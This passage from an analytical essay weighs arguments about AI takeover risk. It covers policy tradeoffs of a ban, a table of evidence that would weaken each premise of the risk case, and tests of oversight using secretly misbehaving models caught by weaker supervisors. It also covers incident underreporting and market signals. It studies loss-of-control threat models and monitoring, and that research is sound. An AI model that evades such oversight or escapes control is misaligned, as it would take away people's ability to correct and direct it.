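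Uncertainty is a bigger problem when choosing a policy. Suppose a worldwide ban would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 0.2 points, because a few governments would control the remaining systems. Someone who finds a 0.1% risk of either outcome unacceptable would have a reason to oppose the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people don't even know the direction of some of these effects. A small probability of catastrophe is therefore a good reason to fund research and look for ways to reduce the risk, but it isn't enough to establish that a particular drastic measure would reduce it.

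### What would weaken each premise

Although no single missed date would refute the case, evidence could count against each of its premises:

| Premise | A finding that would weaken it | Could a market or a short-term forecast supply the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A proof that machines can't do some important kind of reasoning that people can | No |
| Incentive | Nearly everyone gives up trying to build such machines | A market could help, if more capable AI lost money for decades |
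| Control | Oversight methods keep working as AI becomes more capable | No |
| Stakes | Capable agents hold real power for decades without a serious loss of control | No |
| Lead time | Developers and governments repeatedly solve hard oversight problems within months | No, though a forecast affects how much time they seem to have |

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to establish something like the first finding, at least for machine learning, with their intractability proof. Guerzhoy found a gap in it, but a successful proof of that kind could seriously weaken the possibility premise.

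To challenge the control premise, researchers would have to test the same oversight methods on several generations of AI. They could secretly train some models to misbehave and measure how often a weaker supervisor catches them. If the catch rate didn't fall as the capability gap between the models and the supervisor grew from small to large, there would be much less reason to expect control to fail later. The results would also have to hold in real use. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than an older one in its simulated re-enactment, but that trend is too short to settle much.

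A long period without disasters would be evidence too, though it would accumulate slowly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that capable agents are hard to control. Suppose also that the chance of a serious loss of control is 5% each year if they are, and zero if they aren't. One quiet year should lower the 50% to 49%, and twenty should lower it to 26%. So a single quiet year would not be a good reason to dismiss the danger, though people should be less worried after twenty.

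This works only if somebody would notice and report a loss of control. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that companies might not have to report some incidents even under European law. It cites two incidents from 2026 that came to light only later: one in May involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If companies can keep such incidents to themselves, a decade without reports may mean only that companies didn't report them. The agents would also have to be capable and have real power, since twenty years of harmless chatbots would be little evidence about the safety of systems that run banks and armies.

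Markets are especially poor at measuring the chance of extinction, because nobody could profit from correctly predicting it the way an investor can profit from predicting a recession. Calm share prices are therefore weak evidence that the stakes are low. A crash would also be weak evidence of this, because investors could lose confidence in AI companies' profits without learning anything about whether people can control AI systems.

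We can learn somewhat more from a failed short-term forecast. If researchers predict that a method will reach AGI by 2028 and it stops improving in 2027, they have learned something about that method, and people may reasonably decide they have more time. Such failures would weaken the possibility premise only if they continued for many decades, with many different methods and plenty of money. Even then, critics would have to explain why people can't build a machine that does what a brain already does.
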